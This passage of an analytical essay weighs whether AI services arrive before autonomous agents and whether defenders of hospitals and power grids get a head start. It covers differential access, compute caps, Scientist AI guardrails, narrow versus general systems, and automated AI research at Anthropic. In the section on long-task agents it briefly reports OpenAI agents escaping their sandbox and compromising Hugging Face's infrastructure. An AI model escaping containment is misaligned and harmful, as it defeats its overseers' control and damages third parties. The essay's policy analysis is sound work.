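Branwen's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more convenient. A system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system must find the point on a line that separates two categories. If its examples are drawn at random, the number it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. If it picks each example itself, it can keep halving the interval containing the point, so the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, it needs on the order of ten examples instead of a thousand.

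The essay's best-known case is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Training on records of human games brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from those records. The essay also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

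Branwen admits that agents are harder to implement, can need far more computation to train, and may use data less efficiently. Their advantage appears in the long run, as hardware and datasets grow. In the short run, these drawbacks favour tools. Shah similarly expected integrated systems to overtake structured ones only when resources became plentiful.

The essay also uses "agent" broadly. Its examples include networks that choose which part of a picture to examine and programs that search for better training settings. Both make choices, but neither plans far ahead, and Drexler would count both as services. AlphaGo learned by acting, but the resulting system plays Go and stops when the game ends. When another reader raised the essay, Shah similarly argued that separate services can improve AI systems' thinking, so a world of services would get much of this benefit without an AGI agent. He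 still sided with the essay against Drexler overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

### How much of an agent an attacker needs

An agent loop needs little more than a capable model, a program that calls it repeatedly, and permission to act. Karnofsky's two steps, Branwen's argument about bottlenecks and Dai's planner with an executor all apply to this kind of agent. Together they make a strong case that such agents would quickly follow services, since the missing part is mostly ordinary software and customers are willing to pay for it.

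The case is good but less complete for long-task agents. Their parts have to work together for hours or days, recover from errors and keep track of the task, and better planning within each step doesn't guarantee any of that. Commercial demand gives developers a strong reason to work on these problems. Long-task agents are also capable enough for an attacker to do serious harm with them. According to LawAI, a legal research group, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

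A unified agent also needs a goal that persists across years and domains, and a system that serves it throughout. Dai's argument leads to such an agent only if joining services is as easy as he supposed, or if the plan itself supplies the long-term goal. Ngo's merged company and his overseer are more specific routes, but both begin with services that already surpass people at strategy. So defenders may have some time before the agent Drexler most wanted to contain arrives, even if they have almost none before weaker agents do. They could use that time for the surveillance and physical security in his plan, but it would mostly come too late for repairing hospital and power-company software, which the weaker agents threaten first.

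In all of these cases the builder must also be able to use the services. Dai's "someone" could be a laboratory's employee or a paying customer, and a short agent lead time means they could have an agent almost at once. A criminal group without access to a comparable model still has to wait out the diffusion lag, even if it could easily build the agent afterwards. Dai's argument gives no reason to expect a shorter wait, unless the laboratory is willing to sell the group the service of designing an agent.

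## The case that a head start must be created by choice

A third view of the timing problem is that technology alone won't give defenders enough time, because services and agents come from the same models. On this view, developers and governments would have to create the head start, either by giving defenders a capability early, which brings S forward, or by holding agents back, which makes A later. For example, the leading laboratory can give hospitals the repair service before anyone else gets the model, or put off building its own agent. Its choices also partly determine how long a criminal group waits for a comparable model, since it can keep its model private for two years or publish the weights on the day it finishes training.

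Drexler's account already contains some of this. In Section 4 of the report he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, he says his services model both describes how AI will develop and recommends how people should develop it. Developers already build AI as services, and he recommends that they deliberately continue because he thinks this pattern is safer. The words "readily could" leave room for that recommendation, and they appear again in Section 32, where he writes that today's pattern "will (or readily could)" grow into comprehensive services.

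Drexler hoped that choosing to create a head start would require little sacrifice, since his guidelines would not try to slow competitive development. He also describes early work on defences as a form of "differential technology development", Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But he leaves open how the interests of powerful, cautious actors might align well enough for them to do this work.

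### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, writes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching a level already reached keeps getting cheaper. A government that wants to track the best models can watch a few enormous computing clusters. If it wants to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to monitor cheaper and cheaper machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

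Toner concludes that trying to block the spread of such an ability indefinitely would be both invasive and ineffective. But there is still a delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests training the staff of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

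Toner gives two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping new models private, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming. A clear forecast lets people start preparing before the ability exists, and much of what she proposes needs no AI.

In the invented example, defenders needed 18 months of hardening after the repair service arrived. If six of those months go to listing machines, training staff and arranging shutdowns, and a good forecast lets defenders finish that work beforehand, only 12 months of hardening remain after date S. The margin over the criminal group then grows from two months to eight, but the laboratory's own agent still arrives eight months before the hardening is finished.

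*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already presented adaptation as a crucial complement to restricting what models can do. Toner's version adds a deadline, and she doubts that people will always meet it. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she thinks our chances of adapting in time are poor. Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

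### Why leaders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a model of where such a delay comes from. A developer spends an amount *i* on computing. Hardware turns the money into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, so performance is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ stands for the price-performance of hardware and *f*ₐ for the efficiency of algorithms. Both improve over time. This has an "access effect", in which a given performance costs less to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys a better model.

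In an example from Pilz and colleagues, the largest developers reach a hypothetical "Capability X" first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and finally individuals. The improvements that let individuals reach it have by then taken the largest developers well beyond it. Those developers can use their better models to find weaknesses before anyone with a weaker model exploits them, and they can afford to run more copies.

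The model gives no length for the delay, but a simple extension shows what the length depends on. Suppose the cost of reaching a capability halves every *h* months, the first developer spent *C*, and an outsider can spend *B*. The outsider then waits

*h* × log₂(*C*/*B*) months.

If the developer spends $100 million and the outsider has $100,000 (both figures are invented), the cost must halve about ten times before the outsider can afford the same system. That takes five years if the cost halves every six months, and two and a half years if it halves every three. Faster progress therefore shortens the buffer even if the outsider's budget stays the same.

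This calculation assumes that outsiders train their own models. They don't have to pay for training if they steal a model's weights or if the developer publishes them, which it can't undo. The lead also shrinks where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did years ago for programs that read handwritten digits. Pilz and colleagues warn that in a field such as biology, even a much better model may not be enough to counter what a weaker one helped to create.

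So the time it takes for costs to fall does delay outsiders somewhat, a partial exception to the claim that technology supplies no delay. People still have to notice that the delay has begun and preserve it. A developer that tests its model poorly may learn of a dangerous ability only after releasing it, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to require thorough evaluations of large developers' models and to set up ways of sharing the results.

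### Giving defenders the capability first

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank IAPS, proposes "differential access", in which developers shape who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Access would depend on the risk. Developers would openly distribute lower-risk capabilities and actively promote them to strategically important defenders. They would control the distribution of medium-risk capabilities, favouring certain defenders, and limit access to high-risk capabilities that could threaten national security (IAPS, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*).

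Under this scheme, a tool that explains known flaws might go to everyone, while a model that finds unknown flaws and writes working attacks might go first to the people who maintain the affected software. Without such an arrangement, defenders may have to start on the day of the public release, as attackers do. Their only head start would then be the time attackers need to build an agent, which Dai thought was close to zero.

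Developers have to balance speed against secrecy when they choose who gets early access. Ten large software companies can keep a model fairly secure but can't repair the custom systems in thousands of hospitals and waterworks. Each extra recipient can help with repairs but is one more place from which the capability could leak.

### Holding agents back

Early access does not change when the agent arrives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want developers to work on a different kind of system, which they call Scientist AI. They divide agency into three elements: intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. One part would propose explanations for observed data, and another would use those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer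 to a question is true. The system would keep no memory between questions. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

Bengio and colleagues regard the arrival date of dangerous agents as very uncertain, and they don't forecast that Scientist AI will come first. They note that companies are already trying to build such agents. They propose "anytime preparedness", running short-term and long-term projects in parallel so that the best available protection is ready whenever the danger comes. The short-term project would adapt an existing leading model into a guardrail, while the long-term project would train a new system from scratch, with much stronger guarantees. They accept that the weaker guardrail may be the only protection ready in time.

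They would also use Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. One reason for building it would be to defend humanity against a rogue system. The non-agentic period could therefore end with people deliberately building an agent.

Dai's planner and executor are a problem for the Scientist AI proposal. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding the results of each action back in. The design doesn't by itself create a long gap between bounded services and autonomous agents. Any delay would have to come from guardrails, security around the system and the law.

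*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) relies more heavily on law. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants developers to build "tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy still lagged behind, but he did not count on the lag lasting. He noted that major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy, and he cited forecasters who gave artificial general intelligence, by some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five.

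Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, which would limit both how capable systems are and how fast they operate. Developers of systems with the dangerous combination would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. More limited tools would get legal protection from this liability. *Engineering the future*, a chapter in the online edition of *Keep The Future Human*, says the restraint would last "at least for a while". Aguirre would allow more independent systems only once science and government were ready for them. If the caps held, nobody would need to know the hardening time in advance, because A would be delayed until defenders had finished.

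Whether the caps could hold is much less certain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. Aguirre answers that specialised AI chips are a similar bottleneck, since only a handful of companies make them. On his website, Keep The Future Human, he says the limits would require less international cooperation than people might think.

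Toner distinguishes between the best models and a fixed level of ability. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from running eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters. Caps on computing could therefore plausibly delay the first unified agent, if that agent needs such a cluster, but they would do little to keep an older hacking tool from criminals.

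### Agents that nobody releases

A laboratory could restrict outside access perfectly and still have a dangerous agent on its own machines. Tighter rules for customers would not have contained the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Toner says her argument covers misuse but not AI takeover, where she is much less confident that adaptation would work.

The laboratory could also hold back its own agent, using the model to repair software first and only later giving it tools and long tasks. Bengio and colleagues would have a guardrail check an agent's actions both during training and in use, and Aguirre's caps on running AI would apply to internal systems too. But in the invented example the laboratory would have to wait an extra 14 months and give up whatever the agent could earn or contribute to research. The case for a chosen head start looks weakest here, because the people who must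 wait would gain the most from going ahead.

### Rivals, and defenders who don't use the time

A laboratory that delays building autonomous agents can't stop its competitors from building them. Bengio and colleagues think commercial and military competition favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will agree more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

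A leader can delay for a short time without any agreement. If its nearest rival is seven months behind, the leader can hold back its own agent for seven months before the rival catches up, but that is only half of the 14 months in the example. Early access depends less on rivals, because a repaired system stays repaired whatever they do next. But the buffer ends as soon as any developer with a comparable model publishes its weights.

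Defenders may also waste the time they get. IAPS warned that attackers could adopt AI faster than defenders. The people who proposed differential access wrote in Lawfare that Anthropic and OpenAI, which both run access programmes, had no concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity where organisations need it most. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* found that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved than large technology firms. Still, when those firms repair their software, everyone who runs it benefits.

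IAPS proposes addressing poor coordination by bringing in the government, which has classified intelligence about threats and is better placed to help with deployment. This is reasonable, but it adds another organisation that has to act before the buffer runs out.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement between the three views comes down largely to six questions:

- Do narrow abilities come first, as Drexler expected? If general models gain many abilities together, defenders have less reason to expect the useful ones early.
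- How does AI research get automated? Separate tools under human direction would fit Drexler's account. If agents do the work, the agents are already there when the best services arrive.
- How long does it take to build an agent from a capable model? Dai's argument needs this to be very short, at least for agents that can do serious harm.
- Which side of cybersecurity matured first? If AI could repair software well before it could attack networks unaided, defenders got some head start without anyone having to arrange it.
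- How long do defenders need? A lead of four months might be ample for software that updates itself and far too short for equipment that operators can rarely switch off.
- How fast do abilities spread? Early access for defenders is worth most when outsiders have to wait a long time for a comparable model.

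## Did narrow superhuman systems come before general ones?

In several well-known cases, a program built for one task beat the best people at it years before a general system could. Drexler's forecast fits that history. If the same happens with the work defenders need, an excellent repair service could arrive long before a general model that somebody could turn into an agent.

The table shows when a narrow system passed the best people or the best earlier method, and when a general model reached a comparable level. A general model here is a language model that can also do many other things. The translation dates are rough, and the narrow systems in mathematics never passed the best people.

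| Domain | Narrow system | General model at a comparable level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue beats the world champion, 1997 | None by October 2026 | 29 years and growing |
| Go | AlphaGo beats a top professional, 2016 | Professional level by January 2026, after special training on Go | About 10 years to professional level |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 far outperforms earlier methods, 2020 | None known | About 6 years and growing |
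| Machine translation | Dedicated systems rival professionals on some news texts, 2018 | About 2023 | About 5 years |
| Competition mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reach silver level, 2024 | Gold level, 2025 | At most a year |

These gaps differ from the head start, A − S, because a general model still has to become an agent and reach hostile users. But a long gap would mean that people could use a superb service for years before any general system matched it.

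### Chess and Go

Narrow methods took decades to beat the world chess champion. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, the first complete chess program ran in 1957, and no program beat a grandmaster until the 1980s. Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second. IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* describes a new chess chip that doubled the machine's speed and helped it recognise more patterns on the board.

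General language models still play chess far worse than specialised engines. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published at the launch of Game Arena, a site where models play each other, said that engines such as Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". In a 2025 tournament for general models, Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen in its final games, according to BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark, found only one model, OpenAI's o3, that could beat the average Chess.com player.

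They have improved quickly since then. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against 2730 for the median grandmaster. By the usual rating formula, Gemini would score about 5% against that grandmaster. Stockfish rated 2085 when limited to examining 100 positions per move. It normally evaluates millions per second, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). The ratings are rough because each model played only 32 games (a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost over $15), but luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall of more than 500 points.

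Bhaskar and colleagues also built a chess-playing language model by connecting a small language model to a narrow chess network that was already near-superhuman. The combined system was rated 2697, close to the median grandmaster. Early in training, it was rated 1782. A version without the chess network was rated 514, the same as a model that had lost all 32 of its games.

Go followed a similar course. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested general models from early 2025 on 1,000 positions and found that they were still worse than beginners. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose an acceptable move 34.3% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a program that imitates a beginner.

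Ma and colleagues then trained a language model on more than 10 million positions annotated by KataGo, a strong Go engine, and used KataGo's evaluations as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model played at about professional level, well below AlphaGo, and could still do mathematics and write code. Like the chess model, it learned its game from a narrow system. A good narrow system can therefore shorten its own lead over general models, because its output can be used to train them.

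### Proteins and translation

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was an open problem for about fifty years. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, also from Google DeepMind, far outperformed every rival in a contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. No general language model is known to have matched it from the chain alone, and a model that needs a structure can run AlphaFold as a tool. Of the five domains, this one supports Drexler most strongly, because AlphaFold is clearly a bounded service, is useful outside a game, and didn't need a general system behind it.

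The evidence from translation is less clear. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system matched professionals at translating news from Chinese into English. Other researchers replied that judges who read whole documents instead of single sentences still preferred the professionals' translations. By about 2023, general models such as GPT-4 could compete with dedicated systems in widely used languages, and many people now get their translations from a chatbot. So narrow systems led for perhaps five years in translation, which Drexler used as his standard example of a service.

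### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal level that year. They solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, using formal languages in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof contained a pretrained language model, so even this narrow system had a general-purpose component.

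A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of its general model, Gemini, had reached gold-medal level. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, whereas earlier systems had needed the problems translated into formal language, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. An OpenAI model also scored 35, and Willison noted that both models had solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. He described Google's as a custom research model, so neither result shows exactly what an ordinary customer could have done that month.

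In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), claimed perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants managed the same, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its answers to the organisers for grading, and Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported its result as the first perfect score by an AI model. Deedy Das, an investor, said he had tried the questions on four other models and all of them scored 42, the maximum. His test was informal, but the companies' claims are easier to believe if several other models could do it too.

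### Why the gaps differ so much

Narrow methods need a way to tell good work from bad and a ready supply of practice or examples. Chess and Go provide both, because the rules determine who won and a computer can play millions of games against itself. AlphaFold, which had no such simulator, relied on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether each attempted proof is valid.

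Go took longer than chess because searching through possible moves works less well in Go. A game's size is roughly *b*ᵈ, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a typical position and *d* is the length of a game. Using figures from Ma and colleagues, this is 35⁸⁰ (about 10¹²³) for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ (about 10³⁶⁰) for Go. Deep Blue's method could never have searched enough of Go, so progress required neural networks that could identify which moves were worth searching.

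Language models learn mostly from text. Ma and colleagues point out that people have written a great deal about how to reason through mathematics and code, while the written material on Go is mainly records of moves. A model trained on textbooks, proofs and programming forums picks up many skills in the same training run. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini reached gold-medal level in programming just two months after it did so in mathematics.

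The dates when narrow systems appeared also make the trend towards shorter gaps look stronger than it is. When Deep Blue succeeded in 1997, there were no capable general models, so the gap in chess was bound to be at least two decades long. When AlphaProof arrived in 2024, general models were already good at mathematics. Today, general models are already close to matching a narrow system when it first succeeds, unless its field resembles Go or protein structure, where ordinary text contains little of what a model would need to learn.

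### What foundation models changed

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett (2023) critiqued the economic side of Drexler's report. He thought it had neglected foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts cheaply to many tasks. The report had left him picturing developers who train a separate model for each task, with automation spreading gradually from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

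He illustrated the difference with invented costs. If automating any one task cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable task and might take decades to reach the rest. If general intelligence instead cost $999 billion to build and each task then cost another $1 billion, the first task would be as expensive as before, but each later one would cost a thousandth as much. A hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion, and society would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

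Barnett himself qualified this. Generality comes in degrees, and he expected it to keep rising smoothly from one model to the next. He guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything would take 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ times as much training. He also expected specialised services to survive because large general models are expensive to run. A company that only wants translation would shrink its model until it did that job cheaply. The chess system supports this, since it outplayed leading general models despite having about a thousandth as many parameters.

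Chess and Go don't fit his simple cost example well, though. General models didn't learn strong play almost automatically along with their other abilities, and the teams that added it relied on engines that other people had spent years building. Where the necessary knowledge isn't in text, somebody still has to pay for it separately.

If Barnett is right about most economically useful work, the training run that produces a good repair service would also produce much of what an attacker wants, and most of the head start would have to come from the agent lead time and the diffusion lag. Barnett saw one possible safety benefit, which was that only a few firms could afford the best foundation models, making their development easier to control. He thought a developer using a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. But a criminal doesn't need customers, and an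 old model may be good enough to attack a hospital that still runs old software.

Barnett still credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one huge one. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed, arguing that AI was already moving towards a single unified system and that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's readers would have expected. Both descriptions are partly true, since one model can run as millions of copies doing separate jobs. For defenders, it matters more that those copies share abilities and faults.

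### The trouble with famous successes

The table would be misleading even if every date in it were exact, because nobody picked its domains at random. Researchers chose chess partly because it was hard for people and easy to score, and later chose Go for similar reasons. Successful projects like these become famous, while narrow systems that never got near the best people rarely appear in such lists. A list of narrow successes will therefore show narrow systems arriving first almost by construction.

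IBM lists drug development, finance and data mining among the fields that Deep Blue influenced, but doesn't claim that its methods beat the best people in any of them. A fairer sample of tasks would include writing a legal brief, teaching a class or planning a hospital's budget. No narrow system came close to the best people at these before language models began to do parts of the work. Even in programming, where results are easy to test, general models overtook specialized ones. AlphaCode, a specialized system that Google DeepMind announced in 2022, performed like a middling contestant in programming contests, and Gemini, a general model, reached gold level three years later.

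Some narrow services have gone for years without a general rival. Whether a new service will do the same depends on whether its task has the features that made chess and protein structure prediction well suited to narrow systems.

### Which pattern security follows

Fuzzers, which date from the late 1980s, are programs that feed another program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. A crash is a clear signal, and each attempt takes very little computation. Fuzzers have found many thousands of flaws, far faster than people could by hand. Static analysers, another old kind of tool, read code without running it and look for known kinds of mistake. They cover a lot of code but raise many false alarms, which somebody then has to check.

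Both kinds of tool are bad at finding flaws that depend on what the software is for. If a hospital's website lets one patient open another patient's records, nothing crashes, and the code may look normal. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know that patients shouldn't see each other's records. That knowledge comes from documentation, laws and common sense, which a language model can use much better than a fuzzer can.

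The most ambitious narrow systems competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in August 2016. Seven machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, write attacks that proved the flaws were real, and repair their own copies without human help. The organisers made this possible by running the programs on a much simplified operating system. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

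Bounded security services therefore came decades before capable general models. Defenders benefited from them, though attackers used the same fuzzers. None of these tools was superhuman at security as a whole, and the larger recent gains, including AI systems finding flaws in real software since 2024, came with general language models. Those systems often use fuzzers and analysers, so the narrow work was still valuable.

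Security looks more like mathematics than like chess. General models learn from enormous amounts of published code and from explanations of how particular flaws worked and were fixed. Developers can also have them practise on test systems, where results can be scored clearly. This practice may improve attack more than defence, because a break-in is easier to score. It either works or it doesn't, whereas a repair has to close the hole without breaking anything else the software does.

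## Has AI research been automated by services or by agents?

Drexler gave automated architecture search as one example of a tool that does part of an AI researcher's job. In a version that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google presented in 2017, one neural network designed others. Each design was trained to recognise small pictures, and its accuracy was the reward used to train the first network to produce better designs. After 12,800 attempts on 800 processors, the best design was about as accurate as the best ones made by people.

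Zoph and Le's search was clearly a bounded service. They chose the building blocks, the images and the score, and the search stopped when its trials ran out. It had much less effect on the field than the transformer, which people at Google designed by hand the same year and which every leading model still uses.

### A service that discovers algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the idea from network designs to almost any algorithm whose results a computer can score. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

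1. Propose: software picks a few earlier programs from a database, puts them in a prompt with their scores, and has a Gemini language model write a changed version.
2. Test: a computer runs the new program and the evaluator scores it.
3. Select: the new program goes into the database. High scorers are likelier to appear in later prompts, but the database also keeps some varied weaker ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

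AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Anybody can check this result by working through the algebra, but Google's claims about its own operations are harder to check. Google said that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity, and that faster code for one operation cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

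Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent, and it is close to an agent loop, although a fixed program decides what happens next. It supports Drexler's view that AI can improve AI without any system rewriting itself, since a Gemini model helped speed up Gemini's training just by returning pieces of code. But AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator to score its answers, so it can't help with a question whose answers nobody knows how to score, such as which experiment is worth running.

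### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

By 2026 the leading laboratories were giving general coding agents much of the work that doesn't fit such a cycle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

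Lines of code are a poor measure of research, as Anthropic admits. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked out what the rise would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In one of the economic models it used, research output is proportional to

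(code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was one half, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research. All of METR's models gave more than double. But if Claude uses twice as many lines as an engineer would for the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and the formula gives exactly double.

Anthropic has also tested agents on research itself. In April 2026 it gave them an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a strong model can learn when a weaker one supervises it. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and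 wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic's results on judgement are weaker. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had made a poor choice and asked various models what to do next. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the colleague's choice 64% of the time. The models' suggestions beat the colleague's choice only about 20% of the time at 127 moments when the colleague had chosen well.

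In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large portions of a task under close direction, and AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

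"Leads" overstates Claude's role, since it suggests that Claude decides what to research. The 26% was also Anthropic's own figure. The company used its own models to make the ratings, based on Slack messages and other internal records. It planned to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also wants to automate research and gave an update on its efforts in early September. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that could advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This target doesn't show how much research OpenAI's agents already do.

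### How much faster the research goes

A laboratory could have thousands of agents at work without improving its models any faster. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and published its findings in November 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 11-week study, in which a small METR team examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

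The estimate is very uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or three times the old one. The benchmark evidence comes from a composite score of many tests. METR's main analysis found that this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other laboratories' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper.

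Readers can't settle these questions for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Employees' impressions are a poor measure of research progress. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the results, and all ten may fail. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

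Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successor.) The card's finding is closer to METR's than it seems. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling.

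Anthropic's public statements about the speedup have tended to be cautious, though. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double, Brinsa reports. In the private version, Anthropic said the speedup was plausibly larger, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the speedup, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

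Some of the recent acceleration in AI began before agents did much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This shows that a change in training methods can speed up progress without agents causing it. Reasoning models don't account for METR's result, though, because they first appeared in late 2024 and METR's baseline period, which runs to October 2025, already includes them.

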